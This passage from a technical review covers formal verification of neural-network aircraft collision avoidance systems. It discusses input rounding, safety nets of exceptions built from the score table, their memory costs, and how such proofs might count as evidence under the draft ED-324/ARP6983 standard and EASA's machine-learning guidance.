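Bak and Tran point out that graphics processors can evaluate the inputs in large batches. But the network still uses floating-point arithmetic after its inputs are rounded, so the check is only valid for the machine that runs it. If developers run the check on the flight computer, and the same input always gives the same output there, the recorded advisories already include every rounding error and no margin is needed.

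Rounding would also simplify the forward analysis. If the cells of the grid match the boxes, each cell has exactly one advisory, and the mixed advisory sets that cause some of the spurious counterexamples disappear. VerticalCAS would need 5.9 million runs of a network instead of 52.5 million verifier queries. HorizontalCAS would need about 3 billion runs instead of 14.8 billion queries. (Sensor error would bring the mixed sets back, because the estimated position may fall in a neighbouring box.)

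The number of boxes multiplies with every additional input, so the approach suits networks with three or four inputs much better than networks that read a camera image. The proof also no longer holds if an engineer later removes the rounding to make the advisories smoother.

### Safety nets

A *safety net* combines a network with part of the table it replaces. The software first checks whether the current state is on a list of exceptions. If it is, the software uses the advisory stored there. Otherwise, it runs the network.

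Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version that Damour, De Grancey and colleagues built in 2021 for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. Damour's team divided the state space into 304,000 boxes along the values of the table, with τ at 0 and both speeds fixed. A verifier then checked whether the advisories the network could give in each box were consistent with the table's. For example, if the table entries around a box all give a left turn and the verifier can't exclude a right turn, the box goes on the list. A fast tool called DeepPoly handled the easy boxes, and slower solvers, including Reluplex, handled the rest. The networks in the two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. Because the verifier covers every point in a box, the agreement also holds between the table's grid points.

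In their own study of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, Christensen and colleagues run the networks at every grid point of the table and list the points where the advisory is wrong, without using boxes or a verifier. In flight, the software rounds each state to the nearest grid point, so this system also has a finite set of inputs.

The networks were trained on the whole table and tested on the same data. This is acceptable here because their purpose is to memorise the table, and there are no new inputs. It would normally be a serious mistake, because it can't show how a network performs on inputs it hasn't seen. The networks were also trained to give only the best advisory instead of all the scores, which reduced the number of errors. Without the scores, however, this safety net covers only encounters with a single intruder.

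| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with at least 4 GiB for a table-based ACAS X and conclude that both safety nets would fit in current avionics. But the 4 GiB figure is for a different and much larger table. A safety net that gives only the best advisory at each grid point could be replaced by a list with one byte per point, which would take 2.05 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS. Both safety nets therefore use more memory than the simplest possible table with the same behaviour.

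Most of the VerticalCAS memory stores exceptions inefficiently, at about 280 bytes each. At that size, the method saves memory only if the network is wrong at fewer than one point in 280, but the VerticalCAS networks are wrong at about one in 45. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to 20 MiB. A list of advisories packed into four bits each would still be slightly smaller, at 17.4 MiB.

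The method looks more useful for the full state spaces in the standards. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 130 million states per network for ACAS Xa. With nine networks, a list of advisories at one byte each would need about 1.2 GB, more than the 512 MB in the flight computer they cite. If the networks made errors as often as the VerticalCAS networks, the exceptions would need about 440 MB in the compact format. For ACAS Xu, with about 1.2 billion states per network and 40 networks, the exceptions would need at least 2 GB even at the lower HorizontalCAS error rate.

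### Agreement with the table

A safety net guarantees that the system gives the table's advisory at every grid point. Whether that advisory is safe depends on the table.

Replacing a network's advisory with the table's could make a system harder to prove safe. An ACAS X table conflicted with the safety theorem of Jeannin and colleagues, and some of the ACAS sXu runs gave a proof for the networks but not for the table. In the safety-net study's HorizontalCAS table, both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove their own system safe when the two speeds were equal.

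If a reachability analysis proves the table safe, and it rounds states exactly as the flight software does, the proof also covers every safety net built from the table, because they all give the same advisory as the table in every state. Developers could then retrain the networks without repeating the reachability analysis. They would only have to rebuild the list of exceptions by running the new networks at every grid point, which would take less than half an hour for VerticalCAS at the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation.

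For the box-based version, the analysis would have to allow for any advisory that the table lists for a box, at every point in that box. Such a proof would cover any network that passes the box checks, with no need to round the network's inputs.

### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Under existing avionics standards, engineers write requirements and trace the code back to them, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a trained network to a requirement. The usual measures of test coverage don't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

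A joint committee of SAE International, a standards body, and EUROCAE has worked on this since 2019 and is writing a single standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE (AS6983 in earlier references). According to the committee's 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the draft covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in service. A network trained on a score table fits that description.

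The draft standard also covers only functions at assurance level C or below. Aviation assigns these levels according to the consequences of a failure, with A for the most severe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B, and that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not accept machine learning at those levels for now. A wrong collision avoidance advisory can steer an aircraft into another one, so the function would probably need level A or B. In that case the first edition of the standard would not apply to it, no matter how strong the proof is.

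The committee had planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and a report on use cases are due in June 2027.

EASA's published guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. The agency invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). Binding rules will take longer. EASA is basing them on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It published a first, general proposal in November 2025 but had not yet published its responses to the comments when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared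 in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The FAA decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes. That function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its suggestions. The FAA has also objected that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed system.

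### Where a reachability proof would count

Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence. Issue 02 contains numbered objectives, some for the trained model (LM) and some for the model as it runs on the aircraft (IMP). The guidance doesn't assign reachability results to particular objectives, but its wording suggests where they could fit:

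| Evidence | What it could support | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory sets for every cell | Stability and robustness of the trained model over its whole operating range (LM-12, LM-13) | Criteria for acceptable advisories; evidence that the verifier is correct |
| Advisory sets with a margin for rounding | The same for the model on the aircraft (IMP-09, IMP-10) | An error bound for the actual processor and code |
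| Reachable set without an NMAC | The safety assessment of the whole system | Evidence for the limits on pilots, intruders and sensors |
| Agreement with the table at every grid point | Verification against requirements (LM-10, IMP-11) | A safety proof for the table |

The proof that no NMAC is reachable is mainly evidence about the whole system, because it depends on the aircraft and the pilot as well as the network. Its assumptions would have to become part of the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the developer claims the system works. This is where the published VerticalCAS proof is weakest, because it assumes that intruders are in level flight, and no airline could use a system designed only for that case.

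Christensen and colleagues make a similar mapping for safety nets. Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning a limit on how much worse a model performs on inputs outside its training data. Statistical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A safety net has no errors relative to the table at any grid point, and the software rounds every state to one of those points, so the bound is zero. They regard this as stronger than any statistical argument, which is true for a table with a known correct answer at every point.

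They also count the check at every grid point as evidence of stability. This is less convincing, because the check shows that the system reproduces the table, including any abrupt changes in the table's advice between neighbouring points.

Their argument for the aircraft objectives depends on where the check runs. A workstation and a flight computer may add numbers in different orders, so the network could be right at a point on the workstation but wrong there in flight, and that point would be missing from the list of exceptions. EASA's guidance already requires an impact analysis after any change to the platform that runs the model. For a safety net, the straightforward solution is to repeat the check on the flight computer after every such change, including a new compiler. A reachability proof with a margin for rounding would remain valid as long as the rounding error stayed within $\varepsilon$.
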